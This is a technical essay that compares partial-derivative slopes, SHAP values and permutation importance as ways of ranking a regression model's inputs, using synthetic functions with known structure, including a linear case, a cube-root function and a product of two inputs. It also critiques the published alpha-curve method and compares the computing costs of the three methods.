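# Partial Derivatives, SHAP Values and Permutation Importance Compared on Regression Functions with Known Structure

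## The three methods and what they can be checked against

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as the price of a house, from other numbers that describe the case. A learning method, such as fitting a straight line, a collection of decision trees or a neural network, uses a table of past cases to produce a function that makes these predictions. That function is the trained model, and each variable it receives is an input. In a small linear model, an input's coefficient shows how it affects the prediction. A neural network with thousands of weights has no such coefficient for each input, so researchers have developed methods to measure how strongly a trained model's output depends on each input.

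Partial derivatives, SHAP values and permutation importance are three of the most common methods for ranking a model's inputs. A partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. A SHAP value is an input's share of the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error after shuffling one input's values among the cases. The three rankings often disagree, and with real data there is usually no way to settle the disagreement because nobody knows the right ranking.

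Synthetic data remove that obstacle. The experimenter writes down a formula, the generating function, draws random inputs, computes the outputs and usually adds some noise. The learning method receives only the resulting table, but the experimenter can use the formula to calculate the ground truth, the exact value of whatever an explanation is meant to report. The experimenter can also add irrelevant inputs, which do not appear in the formula, and check whether an explanation method gives them credit. Imai Aldeia and de França (2021), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, call ground truth essential for judging whether an explanation is correct, and note that researchers working with real data have to set it by rules of thumb.

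In 2003 Gevrey and colleagues used a real ecological data set to compare eight ways of measuring how much each input contributes to a neural network's predictions. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that the true importance of the variables in such data is unknown, so the comparison could not show which method was accurate. They compared the methods on simulated data with known relationships instead. The similarity between true and estimated rankings averaged 0.92 for a method that uses the network's raw connection weights, and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's algorithm, the one ecologists used most, did worst. The most accurate method works only for neural networks, and the ranking of methods may differ for other simulated relationships.

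### Slopes

Write $f$ for a function of $p$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_p$. Its slope with respect to input $j$ at a point $x$ is the partial derivative

$$s_j(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x),$$

the change in output per unit of $x_j$ for a very small step. For a neural network the slope is exact and cheap: Pizarroso Gonzalo (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives*, a doctoral thesis, obtains it with the chain rule, multiplying the weights of each layer by the derivatives of its activation functions. A decision tree is a different matter. Its output is a staircase, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, so its slopes are zero or undefined and the method has nothing to work with.

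There is one slope per input at every data point. To get a single score per input, one summarises them over the $N$ points of a data set, and the thesis uses three summaries. The mean slope is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_j(x^{(n)})$. The standard deviation measures how much the slope varies from point to point. The root-mean-square slope is

$$\mathrm{RMS}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_j\big(x^{(n)}\big)^2}.$$

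The thesis and the earlier software paper *NeuralSens* (2020) call the root-mean-square slope "mean squared sensitivity", which is a little confusing given the square root. Its square equals the squared mean slope plus the squared standard deviation of the slope.

In a linear function, the slope for each input is the same everywhere, so its mean is the coefficient and its standard deviation is zero. A standard deviation well above zero means that the slope changes with position, because of curvature or an interaction with another input. The mean alone can mislead. For example, if $f = x^2$ and $x$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the slope is $2x$. Its positive and negative values average to zero, although the output depends only on $x$. Its standard deviation and root-mean-square are both 2. The root-mean-square slope is the usual importance score because it is zero only if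 the slope is zero at every data point.

### SHAP values

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a group's winnings fairly among its players when different subgroups would have won different amounts. Lundberg and Lee applied the idea to machine learning in 2017, treating the inputs as players and the prediction as the winnings.

To do this one needs a number $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the inputs: the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are present. A model cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps. It keeps the inputs in $S$ at their values in the case under study, takes the rest from a row of background data, computes the prediction, and averages over $B$ background rows $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(B)}$:

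$$v(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} f\big(x_S,\, b^{(i)}_{\text{not }S}\big).$$

With no inputs present this is the average prediction over the background, and with all of them present it is $f(x)$. The SHAP value of input $j$ is then

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

If the inputs are added one at a time in random order, each weight is the probability that a given set of inputs, and no others, comes before $j$. The SHAP value is the average change in $v$ when $j$ is added, taken over all orders. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) gives the three-input case in full. Input 1 comes first or last with weight 1/3 each, and after only input 2 or only input 3 with weight 1/6 each.

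Shapley's rule is the only way of dividing a game's payoff among its players that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total payoff, which here is $f(x)$ minus the average prediction. Players who contribute equally to every subset get equal shares. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. When two games are added together, each player's shares add too.

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires all $2^p$ subsets of the inputs, about a thousand for 10 inputs and over a billion for 30, so the software normally samples some of them and estimates the rest by a weighted regression. Herren and colleagues show that if the model contains no joint effect of more than two inputs, the $2p$ subsets that hold either one input or all but one are enough to divide the joint effects correctly.

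*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two alternatives to filling in absent inputs from background rows. One is to average over only the values that are plausible given the inputs present, and the other is to use a single fixed reference point. The background average and the average over plausible values give the same SHAP values when the inputs are independent, but otherwise give different values for the same model and case.

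A SHAP value belongs to one case. To score an input over a whole data set, the usual practice is to average the sizes and ignore the signs:

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\phi_j(x^{(n)})\big|.$$

### Permutation importance

The recipe has three steps. Compute the model's mean squared error on a data set. Shuffle the column of input $j$ among the rows, leaving every other column and the recorded outputs alone, and compute the error again. The difference is the importance of $j$. Since any one shuffle is a matter of luck, one normally repeats it and averages. In the limit of much data the score is

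$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X'_j, X_{-j}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big],$$

where $Y$ is the recorded output, $X_{-j}$ stands for all inputs other than $j$, and $X'_j$ is a fresh draw of input $j$ that has nothing to do with the rest of the row.

Partial derivatives and SHAP values need only the function, while permutation importance also needs the recorded outputs. This difference matters when the function is a trained model, because permutation importance then depends on whether it is computed on training data or held-out data. When inputs are correlated, shuffling one of them can create combinations that never occur, and the model's output for those combinations may be meaningless.

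The name "permutation importance" also covers more than one quantity. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, proved that the versions in the main software packages for random forests (large collections of decision trees) converge to different values as the data grow. The plain version above measures the rise in squared error for a single fixed model, without dividing it by anything.

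### Main effects and interactions

To see what the scores have in common, it helps to split a function into parts. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 how to do this when the inputs are independent. Start with the overall average, $f_\varnothing = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The main effect of input $j$ is what remains of the output when one fixes $x_j$, averages over everything else and subtracts the overall average:

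$$f_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j = x_j] - f_\varnothing.$$

The interaction of $j$ and $k$ is what fixing both adds beyond their main effects:

$$f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j = x_j, X_k = x_k] - f_j(x_j) - f_k(x_k) - f_\varnothing.$$

Interactions of three or more inputs follow the same pattern, and the sum of all the terms gives back $f(x)$ exactly.

Each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, so different terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. The total effect of input $j$, written $T_j$, is the sum of the variances of all terms that involve $j$, namely its main effect and every interaction it takes part in. It also equals the variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are known, $T_j = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})]$, because fixing those inputs makes every term without $j$ constant.

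The first consequence concerns SHAP. Let the background rows follow the same independent distribution. Then $v(S)$ is the overall average plus every term whose inputs all lie in $S$, since the other terms average to zero. Look at one term alone, say $f_{12}$. It adds nothing to $v(S)$ until inputs 1 and 2 are both present, and then it adds its whole value. Input 3 never makes any difference to it and so gets no share. Inputs 1 and 2 play the same part, so they get equal shares, and the shares must add up to $f_{12}$. Each therefore gets half. An interaction of three inputs splits into thirds by the same argument. Because Shapley's rule is additive, one can do this for every term and add up the results:

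$$\phi_j(x) = f_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k} f_{jk} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k<l} f_{jkl} + \cdots$$

An input's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. Herren and colleagues reach the same formula by writing out the arithmetic for three inputs. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) uses it to avoid evaluating all $2^p$ subsets of inputs when the terms are already known. These terms can cancel. If an input's main effect at some point is 2 and its only interaction, with one other input, is −4, its SHAP value there is 2 − 2 = 0, the same as if the function did not depend on that input.

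The second consequence concerns permutation importance. Suppose the function being scored is the generating function itself, so that $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero and is independent of the inputs. Before shuffling, the expected squared error is the noise variance and nothing more. After shuffling, it is the noise variance plus the expected squared difference between $f(X)$ and $f(X'_j, X_{-j})$. The rise is that second part. Now hold the other inputs fixed. The two outputs are independent draws from one and the same distribution, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice its variance. Averaging over the other inputs gives

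$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-j})\big] = 2\,T_j.$$

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove a more general version in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. When they redraw input $j$ from its distribution given the other inputs, half the rise in squared error is the total effect, whether or not the inputs are independent. With independent inputs, this redrawing is the same as plain shuffling.

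SHAP divides an interaction among the inputs involved, while permutation importance counts the whole interaction for each of them. If $f$ has a sizeable interaction between two inputs, the permutation importances therefore add up to more than twice the variance of the output.

### A linear function worked through

The function $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ has no interaction or curvature, and its inputs are independent and standard normal, so it is a favorable case for agreement among the three methods.

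The slopes are 3 and 1 at every point, and so are the root-mean-square slopes.

The average output is 0, and the SHAP values equal the main effects, $3x_1$ and $x_2$. This follows from the rule that in any linear model, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, as given for instance in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the mean absolute SHAP values are 2.39 and 0.80.

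The total effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the variances of $3x_1$ and $x_2$, which are 9 and 1. Doubling them gives permutation importances of 18 and 2.

All three methods rank $x_1$ first. It is three times as important as $x_2$ by slope or SHAP, and nine times as important by permutation importance. As percentages, $x_1$ accounts for 75% of the importance by slope or SHAP and 90% by permutation importance. Both percentages are correct. They differ because permutation importance is measured here in squared error, which is in squared units of the output. Taking the square roots of its scores, 18 and 2, brings back the ratio of 3.

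Even here, the methods can disagree at a single point. Let $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -2$, so that the prediction is $-0.5$. The slopes are still 3 and 1, but the SHAP values are 1.5 and $-2$, which add up to $-0.5$ as they should. The SHAP value of $x_2$ is now larger in absolute value because $x_2$ is far from its average and $x_1$ is close to its own.

The agreement on the overall ranking also depends partly on the two inputs having the same distribution. Suppose the function is still linear, with no interaction, and the inputs are still uncorrelated. One input is now a switch that is on in 1% of cases, with coefficient 10, and the other is standard normal with coefficient 0.9. The permutation importances are 1.98 for the switch and 1.62 for the normal input, so the switch ranks first. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.20 and 0.72, so the switch ranks second. The rankings differ because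 permutation importance squares the effects, which gives a rare large effect much more weight than averaging absolute sizes does.

Slopes also depend on the units of the inputs. If $x_1$ is a length in metres and we re-express it in centimetres as $u = 100x_1$, the function $3x_1 + x_2$ becomes $0.03u + x_2$. The slope for the length drops from 3 to 0.03, and $x_2$ now appears to matter about 33 times as much as the length. SHAP values and permutation importance don't change, because both depend only on the outputs at particular cases, and those outputs are the same in either unit. For the same reason, they are unaffected by any reversible recoding of an input, such as taking its logarithm. The usual remedy for slopes is to divide each input by its standard deviation, or equivalently to multiply each slope by it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also assume inputs scaled this way when they treat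 the squared coefficients of a linear model as importance scores. All of this holds for a fixed function. Rescaling inputs before training can change what some learning methods learn, and then all three scores may change.

### The trained model and the generating function

Every formula above takes a function $f$, which in an experiment with synthetic data can be either the trained model or the generating function. A person refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did with the application, even if the model is wrong about the world, while a biologist who trains a model on gene measurements mostly wants to know about the biology. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named these two aims in arguing about how SHAP should treat absent inputs, and concluded that the right choice depends on the application. An explanation is faithful when it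 agrees with the ground truth for a stated question about a stated function, so anyone who calls a method faithful should say which function they mean.

A small example shows how the two can differ. The generating function is still $3x_1 + x_2$, but there is now an irrelevant input $x_3$, also independent and standard normal. A learning method fits noisy data and returns $2.8x_1 + 1.1x_2 + 0.2x_3$.

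| Input | RMS slope: generating function | RMS slope: trained model | Mean absolute SHAP: generating function | Mean absolute SHAP: trained model | Permutation importance: generating function | Permutation importance: trained model, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 2.8 | 2.39 | 2.23 | 18 | 16.8 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 2 | 2.2 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

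Slope and SHAP give $x_3$ some importance, which is correct for the trained model but wrong for the generating function, since only the model uses $x_3$. Permutation importance gives it none, because the outputs do not depend on $x_3$ and the model's use of it adds the same error before the shuffle as after. For $x_1$ the trained model's score is $2 \times 3 \times 2.8 = 16.8$, twice the product of the true and learned coefficients. Permutation importance on held-out data therefore depends on both functions, and is large only when the model uses an input that helps to predict the output. Measuring the error against the model's own predictions instead of the recorded outputs would make it a score of the trained model alone, and $x_3$ would get 0.08.

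A score can miss the truth about the generating function for two reasons, which Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) call model error and estimation error in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. Model error is the gap between the importance in the population and the importance that the fitted models imply. Estimation error comes from computing that implied importance on a limited sample. Their experiments report only the sum of the two. Synthetic data make it possible to separate them partly, because one can run the same software on the generating function. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) took a similar approach. It applied SHAP to the process that had produced its synthetic data, resampling the absent inputs 1,000 times, and used the result as ground truth. It also warns that a model may learn other patterns, in which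 case an explanation true to the model would differ from that ground truth.

Knowing the generating function doesn't settle what "important" should mean. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish an input's value for prediction on its own, its extra value once all the others are known, and its Shapley share of the total. For $3x_1 + x_2$, all three are 9 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, but they agree only in very special cases, such as when the function has no interactions and its inputs are independent.

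A model can closely match the generating function and still have very different slopes. A model whose error is $0.01\sin(1000x)$ is never wrong by more than 0.01, yet its slope can be wrong by 10. SHAP values are safer because they are averages of differences between outputs. If the model is within 0.01 of the generating function everywhere, no SHAP value can be off by more than 0.02. However, filling in absent inputs can take the model to cases unlike any it was trained on, where its error may be larger.

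Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested slopes and attributions such as SHAP values on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation model of chaos in weather science. They trained a neural network to forecast the system's state a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance on held-out data. From the equations they derived separate references for slopes and for attributions. The network's slopes and attributions could both be furthest from their references where its forecasts were most accurate.

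## A cube-root function that is steep in one narrow region

A neural network can forecast well and still have the wrong slopes, as the Lorenz-63 experiment showed, so it helps to begin with a case in which nobody trains anything. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, wrote down the function

$$Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3}$$

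and drew 50,000 rows of inputs, each from a standard normal distribution. They added several irrelevant inputs. (Their number varies between five and seven in different parts of the paper, which makes no difference to any score.) They derived the slopes and SHAP values from the formula itself, with no noise, so that modelling error could not blur the comparison.

The function is quadratic in $X_1$ and linear in $X_2$. $X_3$ enters through a cube root, whose graph is vertical at zero and fairly flat away from it, and a factor of 1/10 keeps its contribution small. The question in this experiment is whether an importance method should detect such an input.

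### The scores

Pizarroso and colleagues concluded from the slopes that $X_2$ is linear, $X_1$ is nonlinear and $X_3$ is "almost irrelevant", though $X_3$ scores above the inputs that are truly irrelevant. They drew the same conclusions from SHAP. Their permutation importances were nearly proportional to the mean absolute SHAP values, but they note that permutation importance does not show the shape of a relationship.

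Most of the exact scores can be derived in a few lines because the function is a sum of one-input terms and so has no interactions. With independent inputs, each SHAP value is that input's main effect: $x_1^2 - 1$ for the first, $2x_2$ for the second and $\frac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{x_3}$ for the third. Each input's permutation importance is twice the variance of its main effect.

| Input | Mean slope | Root-mean-square slope | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | Share of output variance |
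|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 2 | 0.97 | 4 | 33.3% |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 8 | 66.6% |
| $X_3$ | 0.083 | infinite (about 0.4 in a sample of 50,000) | 0.086 | 0.016 | 0.13% |
| Irrelevant inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The permutation importances seem to resemble the SHAP column less than Pizarroso and colleagues suggest, but the square roots of the importances (2, 2.83 and 0.13) are close to the SHAP proportions. An error measure in the units of the output would give these square roots.

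SHAP and permutation importance both put $X_2$ well ahead of $X_1$. The root-mean-square slope has them level, although $X_2$ accounts for twice as much variance. The reason is that a parabola goes down and comes up again, so its steep stretches on the two sides partly undo each other, while a straight line of the same typical steepness keeps carrying the output in one direction. (A general inequality between slopes and total effects lies behind this; it comes up with the Ishigami function.)

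The entry for $X_3$ needs more explanation. Its slope is

$$s_3(x) = \tfrac{1}{30}\,|x_3|^{-2/3},$$

so the squared slope grows like $|x_3|^{-4/3}$ near zero, and the average of that over a normal distribution is infinite. A finite sample always gives a finite number, because no row lands exactly on zero. For 50,000 rows the root-mean-square slope typically comes to about 0.4, which fits the low ranking that Pizarroso and colleagues found. But the figure keeps growing with the sample, roughly as its sixth root. At around a billion rows $X_3$ would draw level with the other two, and beyond that it would rank first, with 0.13% of the variance.

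### How to read an α-curve

The remedy that Pizarroso and colleagues propose for localised effects is to look at a whole family of averages of the slopes. For any exponent α of at least 1, the α-mean of input $j$ is

$$M_{\alpha,j} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|s_j(x^{(n)})\big|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

At α = 1, $M_{\alpha,j}$ is the average of the absolute slopes, at α = 2 it is the root-mean-square slope, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the largest absolute slope in the data. The α-curve plots $M_{\alpha,j}$ against α. In practice it is computed for α from 1 to 16, with the maximum added at the far right. Raising α gives more weight to the steepest rows, so the curve never falls.

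They justify the family with a theorem. Suppose one nudges input $j$ by a small amount in every row, a different amount for each row if one likes, and asks how large a change in the outputs a set of nudges of a given size can produce. The answer depends on how one measures the size of a list of numbers. The $L^p$ norm is the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of the absolute values. If one uses it for the nudges and the $L^q$ norm for the output changes, and lets the nudges shrink to zero, the largest possible ratio of the two is

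$$N^{1/\alpha}\,M_{\alpha,j}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{pq}{p-q},$$

whenever $p > q$. When $p \le q$ it is the largest slope, since the best strategy is then to spend the entire nudge on the single steepest row. Each value of α thus answers a legitimate question about sensitivity. Unless there is a reason to prefer one way of measuring size, they recommend looking at the whole curve.

A curve that stays at zero belongs to an input that the function ignores. If it is flat above zero, the function is equally steep in every row, which Pizarroso and colleagues read as a linear effect. A steady rise from small α onwards means that the slope varies across much of the data, and a low, flat start followed by a sharp rise means that a few rows are far steeper than the others. The cube-root function supplies one example of each:

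| Input | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.60 | 2 | 2.6 | about 8.5 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $X_3$ | 0.083 | about 0.4 | about 3.6 | about 50 |

The approximate figures are typical values for 50,000 rows. $X_3$ starts far below the other two and has overtaken both by about α = 4, consistent with the reported rapid increase.

A rising curve can come from an interaction, such as the product of two inputs, as easily as from curvature in the input itself. This acknowledged limitation also applies to the standard deviation of the slopes. The flat-curve rule requires a smooth function. The slope of $|x|$ is −1 on one side of zero and +1 on the other, and because the α-mean ignores signs, the curve is flat. A network built from units that output either zero or their input can represent $|x|$ exactly. The ordinary standard deviation of the slopes would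 detect the change in slope.

### How local is the importance of $X_3$?

Pizarroso and colleagues argue that the α-curve shows a local importance of $X_3$ that the other methods miss. Near zero, the output is far more sensitive to $X_3$ than to $X_2$, so changes in $X_3$ there should cause large changes in $Y$. They say explanation methods ought to detect this.

The first half of the argument is correct, and one can work out how large the region is. The slope in $X_3$ exceeds 2, the slope in $X_2$, when $\frac{1}{30}|x_3|^{-2/3} > 2$, that is, when

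$$|x_3| < 60^{-3/2} \approx 0.0022.$$

About 0.17% of a standard normal distribution lies in that strip, or some 86 of the 50,000 rows. The cube-root term is steep there, but the strip is so narrow that crossing it changes the output by only about 0.026, roughly 1% of the output's standard deviation. Over the same distance, $X_2$ would change the output by 0.009, about a third as much as $X_3$.

The height of the spike also depends more on the sample than on the function. The slope goes to infinity at zero, so the largest slope in the data depends on how close the nearest row is to zero. For 500 rows the typical largest slope is 2.3, barely above that of $X_2$. For 50,000 rows it is about 50, and for five million about 1,070. Lower values of α have the same problem, because the population α-mean of $X_3$ is infinite for every α of 1.5 or more. The curve converges as the data grow only for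 α between 1 and 1.5, where $X_3$ is far below the other two inputs.

The theorem behind the curve assumes a function with continuous second derivatives, but the cube root has no finite derivative at zero. The curve can still be computed because the function is smooth around each individual row. However, the theorem concerns nudges small enough for the slope to stay roughly constant, and for the steepest row in a sample of 50,000 that means nudges well below 0.00002. The paper mentions that outlying slopes can distort the right-hand end of a curve and says the effect should generally be marginal, but in its synthetic example this effect produces the main finding.

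SHAP values also show the steep region if they are plotted against $X_3$. They follow the cube root, rising from −0.05 at $x_3 = -0.125$ to 0.05 at $x_3 = 0.125$, which is nearly a third of their whole range within a quarter of a standard deviation. A summary plot hides this jump because it puts all inputs on one axis, and the SHAP values of $X_1$ run from −1 to about 17, while those of $X_3$ stay within about 0.16 of zero. The mean absolute SHAP value also hides the jump, as any single average would.

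The analysis so far concerns the generating function, but α-curves are intended for trained models, and a trained network would probably have no spike. Suppose a network replaces the cube-root term with a straight line for $x_3$ between −0.125 and 0.125 and gets everything else right. Its error is never more than 0.02, and it leaves about three millionths of the output variance unexplained, so correcting the error would barely reduce the training loss. Its steepest slope in $X_3$ would be 0.4, and the α-curve of $X_3$ would lie below that of $X_2$ at every α.

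### The case for keeping $X_3$

A better argument for the method concerns screening, the step in which an analyst drops the inputs that seem not to matter. Pizarroso Gonzalo ran the same cube-root test in his thesis and concluded that $X_3$ should stay in the model, even though it seems removable judging by its root-mean-square slope. He and his co-authors propose, as a general rule, dropping an input without further study only if its largest slope is low. Their example is an input that does nothing in most conditions but switches the system into another mode when it enters a critical range.

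Such inputs exist, and average scores do handle them badly. Suppose we replace the cube-root term with a smooth switch,

$$\frac{10}{1 + e^{-(X_3 - 3)/0.05}},$$

which is close to 0 for most rows and close to 10 once $X_3$ passes 3. That happens in about 70 rows out of 50,000, and for those rows it matters more than anything else in the function. The mean absolute SHAP value of $X_3$ is now only 0.028, a third of what the harmless cube root received. Its permutation importance is about 0.23, against 4 and 8 for the other inputs. An analyst who screened on either score could easily discard it. The α-curve would not let that pass, because the switch has a slope of 50 at its centre.

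But 50 is also the typical largest slope of the cube root in a sample of this size. The α-curve therefore reaches a similar height for an input that can move the output by 10 and for one that moves it by 0.026 across its steep strip. The largest absolute SHAP value distinguishes the two with no extra computation because it reflects how far the output moves. It is about 10 for the switch and 0.16 for the cube root. A tall α-curve is a good reason to examine an input more closely, but it is not enough on its own to call the input important.

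A trained network complicates screening further, because irrelevant inputs don't get slopes of exactly zero. Pizarroso Gonzalo trained a network with ten hidden neurons on 2,000 rows of $X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus a little noise, with an irrelevant third input. The network's root-mean-square slopes were 1.94, 0.49 and 0.030, compared with 2, 0.5 and 0 for the generating function. The network with the straightened cube root would have a root-mean-square slope of about 0.14 in $X_3$. The two functions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a real effect of this size could be distinguished from an irrelevant input in a well-trained network, even without a spike in the slope.

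### Does SHAP assume linearity?

Pizarroso and colleagues claim that one advantage of α-curves over SHAP and permutation importance is that α-curves don't assume linear relationships between inputs and output. SHAP and permutation importance don't assume linearity either, though the mistake is fairly common. Permutation importance only compares prediction errors before and after shuffling an input, so it makes no assumption about the shape of the function. The confusion about SHAP has a more interesting source.

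Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that stands in for the model at one case:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_j z'_j.$$

This is linear in the $z'_j$, but each $z'_j$ records only whether input $j$ is present (1) or absent (0), not the input's value. Sarpong and Commey describe the same condition as linearity in the mask, where the mask is the list of ones and zeros. Switching input $j$ on adds $\phi_j$, which can depend on the input's value in any way, as $x_1^2 - 1$ does here.

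In his thesis, Pizarroso Gonzalo writes the formula with each SHAP value multiplied by the value of its input, and lists linearity among SHAP's disadvantages. The cube-root function shows that this formula is wrong. Take a row with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, where the output is 4 + 2 + 0.1 = 6.1 and the average output is 1. The SHAP values are 3, 2 and 0.1, and adding them to the average gives the correct output, 6.1. Multiplying each by its input first gives 1 + 6 + 2 + 0.1 = 9.1. The authors' own SHAP plot also contradicts the claim of linearity, since they used it to identify $X_1$ as nonlinear.

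Lundberg and Lee do assume linearity elsewhere in their paper, as an optional shortcut for computing SHAP values. Instead of averaging the model's output over many background rows, one can run the model once with the absent inputs set to their averages. This gives the same answer for a linear model but not for $X_1$, because the average of $x_1^2$ over the background is 1, while the square of the average input is 0. The shortcut would give $X_1$ a value of 4 in the row above instead of 3. Deep SHAP, their fast approximation for neural networks, also replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with linear ones. Both methods rely on linearity, although the definition of the SHAP value doesn't require it.

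Pizarroso and colleagues also suggest that SHAP overlooks interactions because it treats inputs as independent. Filling in absent inputs from background rows does ignore correlations between the inputs, but interactions still count towards the SHAP values of the inputs involved.

### Computing cost

The remaining advantage they claim is speed, and here they are on firmer ground. They timed the three methods on networks with one hidden layer, using synthetic regression data with 5 to 100 inputs, 100 to 5,100 rows and 10 to 200 hidden neurons, all on a laptop. The α-curves were the fastest throughout and permutation importance came second. SHAP was the slowest, and above 20 inputs it needed so much memory and time that they could not run it. (In discussing the cube-root test they call permutation importance much cheaper than the other methods, which doesn't square with these timings.)

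One backward pass through a neural network gives the slopes for all inputs and takes about as much computation as a prediction. After that, each further value of α needs only a little arithmetic. Permutation importance needs a fresh set of predictions for every input and every shuffle. The paper lists $p^2N$ model evaluations for $p$ inputs and $N$ rows, but $pN$ per round of shuffling is enough. For SHAP it lists $N \cdot 2^p$.

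That last figure applies only if one uses every subset of the inputs, either directly or with Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression method. With the usual sampling, the amount of computation depends on how many subsets one draws. The table compares these options for 10,000 rows and 20 inputs, assuming 10 shuffles per input, 100 background rows and, in the sampled version, 2,000 subsets.

| Method | Model evaluations | With 10,000 rows and 20 inputs |
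|---|---|---|
| Slopes of a neural network | about $N$ forward and backward passes | 10 thousand |
| Permutation importance, $K$ shuffles | $N(1 + pK)$ | 2 million |
| SHAP, $m$ sampled subsets, $B$ background rows | $N B m$ | 2 billion |
| SHAP, all subsets | $N B\,2^p$ | 1 trillion |

In this example, sampling reduces the computation SHAP needs by a factor of about 500, but SHAP still needs a thousand times as much as permutation importance. Sampling also introduces random error into the SHAP values.

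Other algorithms avoid the subsets by using the structure of the model. For a linear model the coefficients are enough. For collections of decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced Tree SHAP, which computes exact values in time proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ the maximum depth. The direct method takes time proportional to $TLp\,2^p$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With 100 trees of depth 6, 64 leaves each and 30 inputs, Tree SHAP takes about 230,000 steps per row and the direct method about 200 trillion. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) counts 24 algorithms and finds that those that work for any model are slower and give random estimates, while those made for one kind of model are much faster.

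Still, computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every model. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that the difficulty depends on the type of model, how one fills in absent inputs and what one assumes about the distribution of the inputs.

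Pizarroso and colleagues don't name the SHAP algorithm they timed, so it is hard to say how far their timings apply to SHAP in general. They describe SHAP as avoiding the full set of combinations, which seems inconsistent with a running time that grows as $2^p$. The exponential term also cannot explain why they could run SHAP on only 1,000 randomly chosen rows of the California housing data, which has 8 inputs and therefore just 256 subsets of inputs. A more likely cause is the number of rows to explain multiplied by the number of background rows, which a smaller background sample would have reduced.

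Pizarroso Gonzalo's earlier timings, on a data set of song recordings with up to 10,000 rows, used a different SHAP routine that estimates the values by random sampling. SHAP was again the slowest method he tried, slower than both permutation importance and partial derivatives. The speed ordering of the three methods therefore seems reliable for neural networks, even though running time grows exponentially only with exact enumeration.

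## The product of two inputs

The cube-root function is a sum of one-input terms, so it could not show how the three methods treat an interaction. The simplest function that can is

$$f = x_1x_2,$$

again with independent standard normal inputs. Fix $x_1$ and average over $x_2$, and the result is $x_1\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$ for every value of $x_1$. The same holds with the inputs swapped. Neither input has a main effect, so the interaction term $f_{12}$ is the entire function. Such a function is a pure interaction.

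### The scores

The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$. Over the data it has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and root-mean-square 1. The slope in $x_2$ has the same three values.

SHAP splits an interaction of two inputs equally between them, and here there are no main effects to add, so

$$\phi_1(x) = \phi_2(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2,$$

and the mean absolute SHAP value is $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ for both.

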